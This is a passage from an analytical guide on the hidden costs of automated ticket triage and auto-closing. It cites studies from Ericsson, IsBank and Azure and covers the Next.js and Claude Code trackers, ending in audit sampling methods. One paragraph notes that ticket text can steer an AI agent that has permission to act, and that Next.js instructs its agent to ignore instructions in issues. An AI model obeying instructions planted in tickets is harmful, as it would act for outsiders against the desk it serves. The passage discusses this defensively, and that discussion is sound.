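Suppose the classifier sends the finance-folder ticket to the storage team. The employee feels the effect first because she still can't open the folder, but she can't tell whether the ticket was misrouted or the support desk is just busy. The storage technician can see the error because the disks are fine and the problem is a permission. The technician can't close the ticket without passing it on.

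The technician may still not know that software chose the queue. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) studied a tool at the telecommunications company Ericsson that has sent some bug reports straight to teams since April 2019. One of the coordinators who assign reports by hand did not know that the tool was also assigning them, and another was unsure. Staff who did know found its assignments hard to dispute. After a wrong automatic assignment, one engineer said, "you have no human to reach out to".

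Recognising a misroute doesn't guarantee a quick correction. *Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2021) describes a system that has assigned every software problem report at IsBank, Turkey's largest private bank, since January 2018. A support worker there complained of delays when nobody knew which team was right, or when the right team refused the report. A maintenance leader at Ericsson said reports tend to stay with the first team that gets them. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) traces a bug in the Eclipse programming tool that stayed with one developer for nearly nine months before another took it over and fixed it. The record doesn't show whether the first developer ever looked at it.

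Some misroutes never prompt a rejection. The laptop ticket is one, because the hardware team can close it after sending out a new laptop.

### A priority that is too low

*DeepTriage* (2020) describes how cloud services handle incidents, meaning faults that may affect customers. Each incident has a severity from 0, the most serious, to 4. At levels 0 to 2, the system phones or pages an engineer, and tries a second if the first doesn't answer. A level 4 incident can typically wait two or three days.

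If a classifier assigns level 4 to an outage that should be level 1, the engineers don't get the page that would prompt them to check the classification. Customers feel the effect first, and all they can see is slow support.

A priority label that is too low can also slow the work after someone opens the ticket. In their model of the process at Ericsson, Borg and colleagues assume that low-priority reports may go to less experienced engineers, who may drop them when something more important arrives. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that low-severity incidents at Microsoft took much longer to resolve than medium- or high-severity ones because teams often left them open. A serious incident mislabeled as low-severity could face the same delay.

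By contrast, people notice at once when a priority is too high. A developer at Ericsson said it would be "complete suicide" to automate the field for a bug's criticality, because marking a bug as a "stopping issue" essentially means mandatory weekend work. Engineers who come in on a Saturday to fix a trivial bug will complain that day. A desk that judges its priority classifier by complaints will therefore hear mostly about priorities that are too high. If it adjusts the classifier to stop those complaints, the classifier will probably set more priorities too low.

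### The wrong category with the right team

Now suppose that one team handles both Access and Administrative rights, and the classifier puts the finance-folder ticket under Administrative rights. The team restores the permission and closes the ticket. The error doesn't affect the employee, and the technician has no reason to correct the field. It first affects whoever uses the category counts months later, such as a manager deciding whether to buy a self-service tool for folder permissions. The manager sees a plausible total and can't tell which tickets were misclassified.

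Many such errors can build up in software projects. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026) examined five public collections with more than 55,000 reports, all supposedly about bugs. Researchers use these collections to test programs that read a bug report and rank the source files most likely to contain the fault. A language model re-sorted the reports into 13 categories, including feature requests, documentation and code cleanup. On average, 34.82% of the reports were not about bugs, and the share ranged from 29% to 44% across the collections.

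The language model made mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 382 reports by hand and found that 120 (31%) were not about bugs, so the true share may be slightly lower than the model's figure.

The wrong labels had made the fault-finding programs look better than they were. Asad and colleagues tested six of them on one of the collections, using mean reciprocal rank. This measure gives a program 1 point if the first correct file is at the top of its list, ½ if it is second and ⅓ if it is third, then averages the points. When the researchers removed the mislabelled reports, the scores fell by between 4.68% and 21.74%, but the order of the six programs didn't change. A service desk's statistics could be wrong in the same way, with the busiest category still first but the gaps between categories too large or too small. If the desk trains its next classifier on these labels,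 the errors can also carry over.

### The catch-all label

A ticket labelled Miscellaneous usually goes to a general queue. The staff of that queue are affected first, because they have to do the triage that the classifier was supposed to do. They also have little basis for calling the label wrong, since almost any ticket could count as miscellaneous. The desk records the ticket as an automatic decision, so the classifier's coverage overstates the work it has saved. A new problem can also grow unnoticed. If 40 employees report trouble with a new expenses system and all 40 tickets go to Miscellaneous, no other category's count rises.

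Evidence about catch-all queues is thin. ITPro's *The hidden cost of AI support* warns that some queues become "dumping grounds for badly categorized tickets", but its author works for a vendor and gives no figures. *Scouts* (Gao, Yaseen and colleagues, 2020) does give figures for a named team that attracts other teams' work, based on nine months of incidents involving the physical networking team of Microsoft's Azure cloud. That team received one in every ten misrouted incidents, while each of the hundreds of other teams typically received between one in 100 and one in 1,000. On a median day, 35% of the incidents the networking team worked on had their cause elsewhere. The team is almost always a reasonable guess because a network fault could explain almost any symptom.

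### What misroutes cost

In the Azure records, misrouted incidents took ten times as long to resolve as incidents that went directly to the responsible team. Gao and colleagues warn that the comparison is probably biased, since a difficult incident is more likely to pass through several teams and would take longer anyway. They also read 200 rerouted incidents and found that in 122 of them, at least one team had joined the investigation unnecessarily because its component was a plausible cause. For a fifth of the misrouted incidents, direct routing to the networking team could have more than halved the time to restore service. Across all teams, better routing could have saved an average of 97.6 hours of investigation a day.

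Perfect routing would have cut the time to restore service by 32% for low-severity incidents and 47.4% for medium-severity ones, but by only 0.15% for high-severity ones, because every team joins the most serious investigations. Sending a serious incident to the wrong team therefore does almost no harm if it is correctly marked high priority, but it loses that protection if it is marked low priority.

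An earlier study of 20 Microsoft services, *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019), also reports a tenfold delay, but its figure is much weaker evidence. It found that teams reassigned between 4.11% and 91.58% of incidents, depending on the service, with a rate below about 11% for half of the services. Reassignment reportedly multiplied triage time by 10.16 on average. For every service, however, the reported multiple equals 1 divided by the reassignment rate, apart from rounding. For example, the service with a rate of 4.11% has a multiple of 24.32, and the one with 91.58% has 1.09.

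This would happen if the researchers counted triage time as zero for incidents that reached the right team first, and then divided the average time for reassigned incidents by the average for all incidents. Whatever the reason, the multiples contain no information about delay that isn't already in the reassignment rates. The rates are still useful because they show that many serious incidents went to the wrong team first. They were 1.39% at the highest severity, 41.42% at the next level and 14.81% at the lowest.

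Tickets that belong to no team can move around the most. *Issue Report Validation in an Industrial Context* (2023) covers 111,534 reports that IsBank sent to its software company in 2022. Reports that the company returned to the sender had changed teams 0.74 times on average, compared with 0.34 times for those it completed. Gao and colleagues saw the same thing at Azure, where 28 of the 200 rerouted incidents came from customers' own settings or excessive workloads. Engineers ruled out one internal team after another before they looked outside the company.

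### How often people misroute tickets

Many of these misroutes were human decisions. In the 2019 Microsoft study, on-call engineers usually chose the team by hand. *Towards Effective Bug Triage with Software Data Reduction Techniques* (2017) cites an earlier finding that people reassigned more than 37% of manually triaged bug reports.

Reassignment is an imperfect measure of error. *EnHMM* (2021) lists five reasons for changing a bug report's fields, including balancing the workload and finding the root cause, and neither implies that the original entry was careless. The measure also misses wrong labels that nobody changes.

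At IsBank, help-desk clerks chose the right team for 86.4% of reports, and the classifier that replaced them did so for 83.1%. At Ericsson, people assigned about 75% of reports correctly. The tool was about as accurate, but only on the 30% of reports it was confident enough to assign by itself.

People also become less accurate when an organisation changes. When IsBank moved part of its core banking system to new technology, three new teams took over the work of one old team. The clerks' accuracy fell from 88.9% to 81.9% and took about two and a half months to recover.

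Despite the lower accuracy, IsBank's average time to close a report fell from 3.26 days in the two months before the bank introduced the classifier to 2.61 days in the two months after. Not all of this drop can be attributed to the classifier, because the bank changed its rules for misroutes at the same time. Teams that received a report by mistake often used to send it back to the help desk, but now they forward it themselves. Borg and colleagues estimate that teams at Ericsson resolved automatically assigned reports about 21% faster.

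How a ticket is written also affects whether it reaches the right team. In their 2025 study of Microsoft's generative AI services, Chen and colleagues found that 90.7% of the incidents that monitoring software detected went to the right team first time, while teams reassigned 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people detected. Monitoring software often includes in the title the name of the faulty service, which a person reporting a problem may not know. Newer classifiers are improving on these results. *Intelligent Triage* describes a language model workflow that ran in Azure for more than six months and improved accuracy by 10 percentage points.

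Human error lowers the break-even probability, as the section on thresholds explained, and the difference is large at Ericsson. A manual assignment there takes three senior engineers two minutes each, or 0.1 hours in total, and one interviewee estimated that a misroute wastes 5 to 10 hours. If people never made mistakes, the tool would need, under the cost rule, a 98% to 99% chance of being right before it assigned a report. Many teams asked for that level of confidence.

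But if people are wrong a quarter of the time and a misroute loses 5 hours, a manual assignment takes 0.1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.35 hours on average, and the break-even probability falls to 0.73. If a misroute loses 10 hours, it is 0.74. A team that insists on 98% may therefore send many reports to people who are more likely to misroute them than the tool is. The true break-even is probably somewhat higher, because people's 75% accuracy is for all reports, and they may do better on the straightforward ones that the tool is confident about.

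### Security reports filed as ordinary bugs

A security flaw reported in a bug tracker is a well-known example of a rare ticket with serious consequences. A project can safely discuss an ordinary bug in public but needs to keep a security flaw private until it has a fix. *How to Better Distinguish Security Bug Reports* (2019) explains that people without security expertise sometimes report a flaw as an ordinary bug, and gives an example from the Apache Ambari project. Developers may then discuss the flaw openly and fix it in the usual order because it looks to them like any other bug. The first person affected may be a user whose system an attacker has broken into.

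Security reports made up only 0.8% of one set of 45,940 bug reports, or about 370. A classifier that called every report ordinary would be 99.2% accurate on that set and miss every security report. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) describes security labels in bug trackers as incomplete and unreliable, and finds that most errors in data built from them are missed flaws. Neither work estimates what share of security reports carry the wrong label. Specialists would have to read thousands of reports labelled ordinary to find out, which is also why so many wrong labels go unnoticed.

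### Scattered and systematic errors

If the desk's 350 misroutes are spread evenly across eight queues, each team gets about two a working day and can pass them on. Scattered errors also partly cancel out in the statistics. If 100 Access tickets end up under Storage and 100 Storage tickets under Access, both totals are still right.

Systematic errors share a cause and go in the same direction. If all 350 misroutes landed in one queue, that team would get 17 each working day, and its category count would be 350 too high. An Ericsson engineer said that several similar reports about a new problem could arrive within a week and all go to the same wrong team. The tool also confused radio software with the radio hardware and the product as a whole. It sent so many reports to the radio software team that the team asked to have automatic assignment switched off for a time.

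The radio team noticed the errors because they created work for it. A systematic error can last longer if it creates little work for anyone or if people assume it is their own mistake. A script in Google's gemini-cli project, the one with the label loop, shows how such an error can arise. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, the script checks all open pull requests (proposed changes to the code) every 15 minutes and adds the label "status/need-issue" to any for which it finds no linked issue.

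In September 2025, pull request 8531 reportedly dealt with a version of the script that queried a nonexistent field. The query found nothing, so the script treated every pull request as having no linked issue and gave them all the same label. Removing the label by hand would have helped for 15 minutes at most. A contributor who saw it on one pull request could easily assume that the link was missing or badly formatted, but anyone who looked at the whole list would have seen that something was wrong with the script.

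An automated summary on GitHub describes a change to this script as an improvement in reliability. The change replaced a search of the pull request's text with a field called closingIssuesReferences, reportedly the same field that the faulty query could not find. A reviewer who trusted the summary would have had little reason to run the query. The summary also lists as an improvement that the script no longer removes existing labels. Fixing the query would therefore stop new errors but leave the wrong labels in place until somebody deleted them.

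### When checking costs more than the errors

IsBank's experience supports leaving minor errors alone. A clerk needed about 30 seconds to assign a report, so automating 8,000 reports a month saves about 67 hours. The classifier's accuracy is 3.3 percentage points lower than the clerks', so it misroutes about 264 more reports a month. The bank still saves staff time overall if each extra misroute takes up less than about 15 minutes. Aktas and Yilmaz surveyed 14 of the support workers who receive the reports, and 11 agreed that the system was useful.

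Automated classification can save time for a company overall but still add work for the team that receives most of the misroutes. At Ericsson, one team's representative estimated that the tool saved up to 50 hours a week, while another team's maintenance leader said it created extra work that his organisation could not take on.

In the earlier calculation with Gupta's prices, checking every automatic decision would cost the example desk at least 5,300 units more than it saved. If all the errors are minor, the desk is therefore better off letting the receiving teams find them.

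One severe ticket a month can reverse this result. If missing it does more than 5,300 units of harm, a full check is worthwhile even if it prevents only that error and the ordinary misroutes. A unit is the staff time needed to triage one ticket, so if triage takes 30 seconds, as at IsBank, 5,300 units is 44 hours. A harassment complaint that never reaches HR could easily do more harm than that, and much of the harm would fall on the employee rather than the desk.

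A real reviewer would miss some severe tickets. The reviewer in the previous section's table, working through the full list, caught 31% of wrong labels and, after her own mistakes, prevented 70 misroutes. If she is equally good at finding severe tickets, each one has to do about four times as much harm before the full check pays for itself:

| Severe tickets among the automatic decisions | Break-even harm per ticket if the reviewer catches every error | Break-even harm per ticket if she catches 31% |
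|---|---|---|
| Five a month | 1,060 units (9 hours) | 4,300 units (36 hours) |
| One a month | 5,300 units (44 hours) | 21,300 units (178 hours) |
| One a year | 63,600 units (530 hours) | 256,000 units (2,130 hours) |

A targeted check takes much less staff time. The detector for hidden harassment complaints described earlier would flag about 709 tickets a month, including four of the five real complaints. If the person who reads the flagged tickets recognises all four, the check is worth doing once a missed complaint does about 177 units of harm, equivalent to an hour and a half of staff time. The detector's error rates are assumptions, and a desk with only a few past complaints would struggle to build one that accurate. But even if it flagged ten times as many tickets for each complaint it found, the check would be worth doing once a missed complaint did harm equivalent to only about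 15 hours of staff time.

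## Closing tickets automatically and letting people reopen them

The example desk can leave most misroutes for the receiving teams to find, but a closed ticket is no longer in any team's queue. Suppose the software closes the finance-folder ticket with a link to an article about shared folders. No technician will see that the employee still lacks permission, so she is the only person likely to notice the error. To get it corrected, she has to read the closing message, realise that it doesn't help and know how to object.

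Meanwhile the desk's figures improve. The backlog shrinks and the average ticket closes sooner, whether or not anybody solved her problem.

The software projects Next.js and Claude Code have closed many issues in public trackers, where outsiders can count the closures and see how people responded.

### The Next.js backlog

The company Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework for building websites, whose backlog peaked at 3,109 open issues in January 2025. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes how the maintainers first tried closing old issues automatically. A script labelled an issue stale after two years (later 18 months) without activity, then closed it after a further wait. This helped bring the backlog down to 2,244 by 10 August 2026, but the script also closed some reports that the team should have kept, because a real bug that nobody has looked at can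 be inactive for as long as one that was fixed years ago.

The team then built an agent to research every open issue. It read the discussion, searched for related code changes and, when needed, tried to reproduce the bug on the reported version and on current ones. It also looked for evidence against its first conclusion. For each issue, it returned a summary, its sources and a score for its confidence that the issue could be closed. It did not recommend closing an issue solely because it had failed to reproduce the bug. Each investigation took 30 minutes on average, so the whole backlog needed about 1,100 hours of agent time. Up to 200 investigations ran at once.

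The agent could not comment on an issue or close it. Maintainers read the evidence behind every result and made the decisions. By 4 September the project had closed 1,462 issues, including some that maintainers closed outside this review, and 995 remained open. The agent recorded 543 of the closed issues as already fixed, 278 as duplicates and 237 as expected behaviour.

This was a much more careful check than a glance at a category label, but in most reviews maintainers just read the agent's summary and checked the sources it had gathered, so automation bias was still possible. Hernanz doesn't report how often maintainers rejected a recommendation.

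A ticket can also be wrongly closed on the basis of good sources. *AI-Assisted Triage Needs Receipts*, by Streed, gives an example from Prefect, a program that schedules and runs other programs. A user reported a crash that occurred when a container, a packaged program, finished running. Prefect's code already handled the error that the container software Docker returns then, so the bug looked fixed. But the user was running Podman, a substitute for Docker that returned a different error. A maintainer who checked only the relevant lines of code would have agreed to close the report. Running the code helps only if the test uses the same software as the person who reported the bug, who is often the one who knows what that software was.

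Next.js gives people 14 days to object when a maintainer closes an eligible issue. A script posts a comment inviting them to reply with "Reopen:" and a reason. If the person who replies filed the issue or commented on it before the closure, the script reopens it without a maintainer's approval. After 14 days, they have to file a new issue.

The team has since let software close the clearest cases without a maintainer. Every Monday, the agent researches up to 100 issues that have had no activity for at least 30 days. If it scores one at 80 or higher, a second agent looks for reasons to keep the issue open. When both recommend closing, the second agent chooses the reason and writes the comment, and a separate script closes the issue. The team started with a limit of 25 closures a week.

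Asking the second agent for contrary evidence is probably more useful than asking it for another vote, but both agents can lack the same fact, such as which container software the user had. The limit of 25 closures a week is a simpler protection. If 2% of these closures were wrong, the project would wrongly close about one ticket every two weeks, and a worried maintainer could still read every closure from a given week.

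### What three reopenings can tell the project

By 4 September, three of the 1,462 issues were open again. Hernanz reports that 99.8% had remained closed and takes this as a sign that the team got most of the decisions right. That may be right, but the 99.8% also includes any incorrect closures that nobody had successfully contested.

Many people also still had time to object. The project closed the issues over 25 days, so if it kept a steady pace, about 56% of them, or some 820, were still within their 14 days.

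A bigger problem is that the number of reopenings depends on how many people with a wrongly closed issue object. Dividing the reopenings by that share gives an estimate of the wrong closures:

| People with a wrongly closed issue who object | Estimated wrong closures | Share of the 1,462 |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 6 | 0.4% |
| One in ten | 30 | 2% |
| One in fifty | 150 | 10% |

These estimates assume that all three objections were justified. They are also rough because three is a small number, and chance could easily have produced one reopening or eight.

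Nobody has measured what share of people object when Next.js closes issues automatically, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. Some people who reported a bug years ago will have found a workaround, changed jobs or stopped using Next.js. Others may decide that a notice about an old issue isn't worth a reply, even though the bug still affects newer users.

Another project's records show that reopenings can undercount mistakes. The tracker for Pi, an AI coding program, automatically closes every issue and proposed code change from people the project hasn't approved. Ronacher (2026), in *Building Pi With Pi*, counted 2,504 such closures in 90 days, of which the maintainers reopened 17%. Adding issues that an accepted code change referred to raised the figure to 26%, because the team had fixed some problems without reopening the reports. The reopening rate therefore missed about a third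 of the closed items that mattered to the project.

The reopening rate also looks better when tickets are harder to reopen. If the example desk moved its "Reopen" button to a page nobody visits, reopenings would fall and the closures would seem more accurate. To find out how many closures are wrong, the desk has to check some closed tickets whose requesters didn't object, for instance in an audit sample.

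### The Claude Code tracker

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, received about 2,000 new issues a week on its public tracker in early 2026, compared with an average of 36 at Next.js. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) is the fullest account of how the tracker handled them. Claude researched and wrote it at a user's request. It covers only public activity up to 14 March 2026, so it leaves out any internal work by Anthropic's staff on the reports.

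One language model searched for duplicates of each new issue and posted a comment listing any likely matches. A script closed the issue three days later unless the issue's author had given that comment a thumbs-down. A second model gave each new issue labels such as "bug" or "invalid". Another script marked issues as stale after 14 days without activity and closed them after 14 more. A third script locked issues seven days after any closure, so nobody could comment on them.

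Anthropic's script for closing inactive and invalid issues skipped an issue if a person had commented since the warning label was added or if the issue had at least ten upvotes. It also did not mark an issue as stale if somebody was assigned to it. Otherwise, it closed the issue as "not planned" and told the author to open a new one if the problem was still relevant.

azkore estimates that bots made between 49% and 71% of the tracker's 26,792 closures. The lower figure counts the 10,069 closed issues labelled as duplicates and the 3,147 labelled as stale. The higher figure adds those labelled "autoclose" or "invalid" and subtracts about 600 that had more than one of these labels. The sums are right, but a label doesn't record who closed an issue. People can close duplicates too, so even 49% is not a firm minimum. The counts also don't show how many closures were mistakes, and 2,000 reports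 a week about one program must include many real duplicates.

The labels show more about why issues closed. Only 26 closed issues were labelled as needing more information or steps to reproduce the bug from the author, while more than 8,000 were labelled "stale" or "autoclose". In Anthropic's settings, both of these labels mean "inactive for too long". Few of these closures therefore followed a labelled request that the author hadn't answered.

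azkore also describes how the scripts could keep an unfixed bug from getting attention. A user reports it, the software finds a similar report, and the new one closes and then locks. The bug is still there, so the user files another report, which the software matches to the locked one. Each report starts with no comments or upvotes, which makes it harder for any of them to reach the ten that would protect it.

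For example, azkore lists 12 issues about saved sessions, mostly ones that lost their names or that users could no longer find. Users had concluded that the names were lost because the program read only the last part of each session file, and they had proposed fixes. By March, seven of the 12 issues were closed, four of them as duplicates and one as stale. One of the four was the earliest report in azkore's timeline, from 8 January, though it may have duplicated an older issue outside the list. azkore found no comments from Anthropic's staff on any of the 12, and one brief reply on a related issue.

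Users' main complaint was that nobody seemed to read their reports. *Claude Code's Auto-Close Policy* (gentic.news, 2026) quotes one user who wrote that the bot closes everything "with no oversight and no recourse". The user also pointed out that opening a new issue meant copying the old one over field by field.

The maintainers explain their side mainly in notes accompanying changes to the scripts, which cover particular repairs and not the policy as a whole. In one note, Anthropic acknowledged that issue authors saw only a new label, with no explanation, and then a closing message days later. The scripts now post a comment with instructions and a deadline. According to another note, the closing script had ignored comments posted after the warning, so it closed issues even when users had done what was needed to keep them open. The fix made the script check for comments and extended the ten-upvote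 protection from feature requests to all issues.

The volume of reports alone gives Anthropic a strong reason to automate. If reading a report takes five minutes, reading 2,000 a week takes 167 hours, more than four people's working time. Six agents as slow as the one at Next.js could research that many by running around the clock, but people would still have to read 2,000 summaries. The volume justifies sorting and researching reports automatically more than it justifies closing them after a few days of silence.

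### Closing tickets for inactivity

Many projects used inactivity bots before language models could research an issue. GitHub's own version marks an issue as stale after 60 days by default, over four times as long as the Claude Code tracker allowed.

A report can become inactive simply because the team hasn't replied, since a person who has filed a complete report has nothing to add. In *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*, a developer objects that the tracker for Ruby on Rails, a web framework, closed issues after three months even when a second person had reproduced the bug. The developer argues that this hides the size of the backlog and leads to duplicate reports, because people can't find the earlier one.

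The best evidence on these bots comes from *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* by Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023). They studied 20 large open-source projects for a year before and a year after each adopted Stale bot. The study covers pull requests (proposed code changes), not bug reports. For each measure, they estimated what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued.

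In the first month, projects closed 15% more pull requests than expected from the trend, as the bot cleared out old ones. By the end of the year they had closed 10% fewer overall and merged 24% fewer. Reviewers responded 21% sooner to the requests they eventually merged, which suggests they were concentrating on the promising ones. But 14% fewer contributors were active each month. The study did not compare these projects with similar ones without the bot, so other changes may explain part of these differences.

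The bot was more likely to warn about or close complex requests and requests from novices. Novices are presumably also less likely to know that a short comment would keep a request open. Projects with larger backlogs did not use the bot more heavily. Its activity depended much more on how many days of inactivity each project allowed, so the people who configured it could influence how often it acted.

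The maintainers of Bazel, Google's tool for building software, took more precautions. Bazel (2023) started with the oldest issues and planned to work towards a six-month limit. It exempted issues that were in the two highest priority levels, waiting for a reviewer, or not yet triaged. People who disagreed with a closure could tag the triage team, which would review the issue with the responsible engineers. The maintainers still acknowledged that they might have closed some relevant issues.

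The exemption for untriaged issues is especially useful because it stops a bot from closing a report before anyone has assessed it. The priority exemption is weaker because it doesn't cover a critical bug mislabeled as low priority.

### Who has to act, and how long they have

The Next.js and Claude Code trackers differ most in what happened by default. During the first review at Next.js, an issue stayed open until a maintainer decided to close it, while many issues in the Claude Code tracker closed unless a user intervened.

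| Arrangement | What leads to a closure | What can prevent it | Warning period | After the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next.js, first review | A maintainer accepts the evidence | The maintainer disagrees | None | 14 days to ask for reopening |
| Next.js, two agents | Both agents recommend closing | The second agent finds a reason not to | None | People can reopen the issue |
| Claude Code, duplicates | Software finds a likely match | The author's thumbs-down | 3 days | New issue needed; lock after 7 days |
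| Claude Code, inactivity | 14 days without activity | A comment or ten upvotes | 14 days | New issue needed; lock after 7 days |

OrcaSlicer, a program that prepares models for 3D printing, uses a script to close duplicate issues automatically. A bot first posts a comment about "possible" duplicates. If three days pass without a further comment or a thumbs-down from the author, the script closes the issue as a duplicate of the first issue mentioned in the bot's comment. Silence is therefore enough for a possible duplicate to be recorded as a definite one, without any new evidence.

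Silence after a ticket is closed is reasonable evidence that the problem was solved when a person with an unsolved problem would be likely to complain. The employee who can't open the finance folder will probably object within a day, because she needs the folder. But if the employee with the broken laptop receives a new one and a message that her ticket is closed, she may conclude that the company has read her complaint about her supervisor and decided to do nothing. She may then say nothing more, and a desk that treats silence as consent would count a serious error as a success.

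A desk can instead ask the requester to confirm that the problem is gone. Phillips describes this approach at Astro, another web framework, in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count to zero*. Agents reproduce a bug, prepare a fix and give the person who reported it a trial version. If that person confirms that it works, the software submits the fix to the project. Astro reduced its open issues from over 200 to about 30 without automatically closing inactive ones. Some requesters won't reply, so a busy desk would still need a rule for handling their tickets, but it could reserve that rule for routine ones such as password resets.

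The time allowed should allow for people's absences. With a three-day limit, a bot can comment on a Friday afternoon and the script can close the issue on Monday. Fourteen days covers a long weekend but not a two-week holiday that starts on the day of the closure. A warning period before closure keeps the ticket open for longer. In the workflow that Elastic's *Stale Issues* describes, one agent labels issues that appear to be resolved, and another closes them after 30 days unless somebody objects. A reopening window doesn't keep the ticket in the queue, so the desk could make it a month or more. The main reason to limit it is that an old description may no longer match the problem.

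Reopening a ticket is also better than asking for a new one, since it keeps the original text, the comments and the date of the first request. For the finance folder, the closing message could read, "We've sent you an article about shared folders. If you still can't open yours, press 'Not solved' and a technician will take over." A reopened ticket should go to a person, because the classifier would probably close it again if it received the same text.

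### What the classifier is allowed to do

Ticket text is untrusted input, and its author can use it to steer a model that has permission to act. Next.js tells its agent to ignore instructions in issues, but denying an agent permission to close issues is a stronger protection. An agent that can only recommend closing tickets may still mislead a maintainer, but it can't close a whole queue of them by itself.

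The step that researches a ticket and the step that closes it can have separate permissions, even when no person reviews the ticket in between. Astro uses one access key to read the tracker and another to write to it. In the triage software of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, a model makes a recommendation in a fixed format and ordinary code validates it. Anthropic also limited what its models can change. The scripts they use to add labels and post about duplicates now take the issue number from the event that started the run instead of from the model, so these changes apply only to the issue that triggered the run.

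A person can also approve every closure. *Experimenting with AI assisted triaging* describes an agent for Gutenberg, WordPress's editor, that recommends five to ten closures a week and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. The agent is not allowed to close an issue without an explicit command, and it records what the maintainer decided. After enough weeks, the record would show how often the maintainer agreed with recommendations rated 9, which is useful to know before letting software close issues based on such ratings alone.

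A model that can only change labels may still cause tickets to close. Instructions for the labelling model in the Claude Code tracker allowed it only to add and remove labels, but if it added "invalid", another script would close the issue three days later unless a person commented or the issue had ten upvotes. A desk should check what its other software does when a field changes before letting a classifier change that field.

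## Estimating the errors nobody reports

The Next.js project could count the issues it reopened, but not the wrong closures that nobody contested. Similarly, the example desk knows how many tickets its teams passed on and how many employees complained, but not how many automatic labels were wrong. The figure of 350 misroutes a month came from a public collection in which every ticket already had a recorded label to compare with the classifier's. A working desk has no such labels for the tickets its software routes, so someone has to add them.

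### What the desk's own records leave out

Reassignments and complaints both miss errors. Nobody reassigned the laptop ticket, and people seldom notice a priority set slightly too low or a wrong category within the right team. Some reassignments also happen for reasons other than a wrong first label, so a count of them can include correctly labelled tickets while missing mislabelled ones.

Wrong labels can survive even when people work on the ticket. In *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), researchers checked 11,295 issues that software projects had labelled as bugs and linked to code changes made in response. In the median project, 42.3% were not bugs, and most of those were improvements.

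The desk can't estimate unreported errors by reviewing low-confidence tickets. At a confidence threshold of 0.60, the classifier would have misrouted about 40% of the tickets that people triage but only 5% of those it routes itself, and the desk can't work out the second figure from the first. For example, if the classifier confidently misfiles 40 tickets about a new expenses system under Purchase, the error rate among the tickets that people triage doesn't change.

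### A random sample, labelled blind

The desk can estimate unreported errors by auditing a random sample of all its automatic decisions, including tickets the software has closed. A person labels each sampled ticket without seeing the classifier's answer, because people who see a suggested label tend to agree with it. The auditor needs the ticket's original text and the list of categories, but should not see the current queue or the technician's notes, which would give the answer away.

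*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes such an audit. An AI pipeline had searched 19,405 academic papers for models that use legally regulated data. A reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. After the audit, the researchers multiplied one of the pipeline's counts by 0.415, a deliberately conservative figure.

Suppose the desk's auditor labels 300 tickets and finds that 15 went to the wrong team. The estimated error rate is 5%, but another 300 tickets would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* tickets, the Wilson interval, which works well for small rates, is

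[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Here it runs from about 3.1% to 8.1%. Out of 7,050 automatic decisions, that is anywhere from 215 to 570 misroutes a month.

If 1% of the decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 70 misroutes a month.

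Rare errors are even harder to estimate. If one ticket in 1,000 is a misrouted security report, a sample of 300 tickets contains none about 74% of the time. The desk would have to label about 3,000 tickets to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Getting more from 300 tickets

In a plain random sample, nearly half the tickets carry decisions that are almost certainly right. The desk can instead divide the decisions into groups, called strata, and sample some more heavily than others. The table uses error rates from Gupta's results for four bands of confidence score.

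| Confidence score | Decisions a month | Errors among them | Plain sample of 300 | Stratified sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.70 | 1,040 | 160 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 1,140 | 100 | 49 | 75 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 1,500 | 70 | 64 | 75 |
| 0.90 and above | 3,370 | 20 | 143 | 60 |

The last column roughly follows Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as sampling each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of values within it. For answers that are either right or wrong, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the error rate, so it is largest where *p* is closest to one half.

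The auditor will now find more errors because the sample contains more doubtful tickets, so the desk has to weight the results. Suppose the auditor finds 14, 7, 3 and 0 errors in the four bands. The raw error rate is 24 in 300, or 8%. To get the overall rate, the desk multiplies each band's error rate by its number of decisions, which gives about 162, 106, 60 and 0 errors. It then divides the total by 7,050 to get 4.7%. The margin of error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a plain sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 430 tickets to reach 2.0.

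The drawback is that only 60 tickets now come from the most confident band, which nobody else checks. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports a case in which Neyman allocation, based on poor estimates of the spread, gave too few labels to a model's most confident predictions. *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (2024) sets a minimum sample for every stratum. A desk should likewise set a minimum for each category as well as each band.

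Spot checks can also help adjust the threshold. In the simplest method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), a person reviews everything below the threshold and a random share of what is above it. If that share is 5%, each error found above the threshold counts 20 times, because the reviewer had a one in 20 chance of seeing it. Each such error raises the threshold, and each error found below it lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, the share of the classifier's errors that go unreviewed settles at the operator's chosen target.

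At the example desk, 350 of the classifier's 1,530 errors (23%) escape at a threshold of 0.60. To meet a target of 12%, the desk would have to raise the threshold to about 0.70. The method works even with badly calibrated scores, but it assumes that the auditor is always right, and its guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The target also covers all errors together, so the desk could meet it and still miss every hidden harassment complaint.

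### Searching where rare errors are likely

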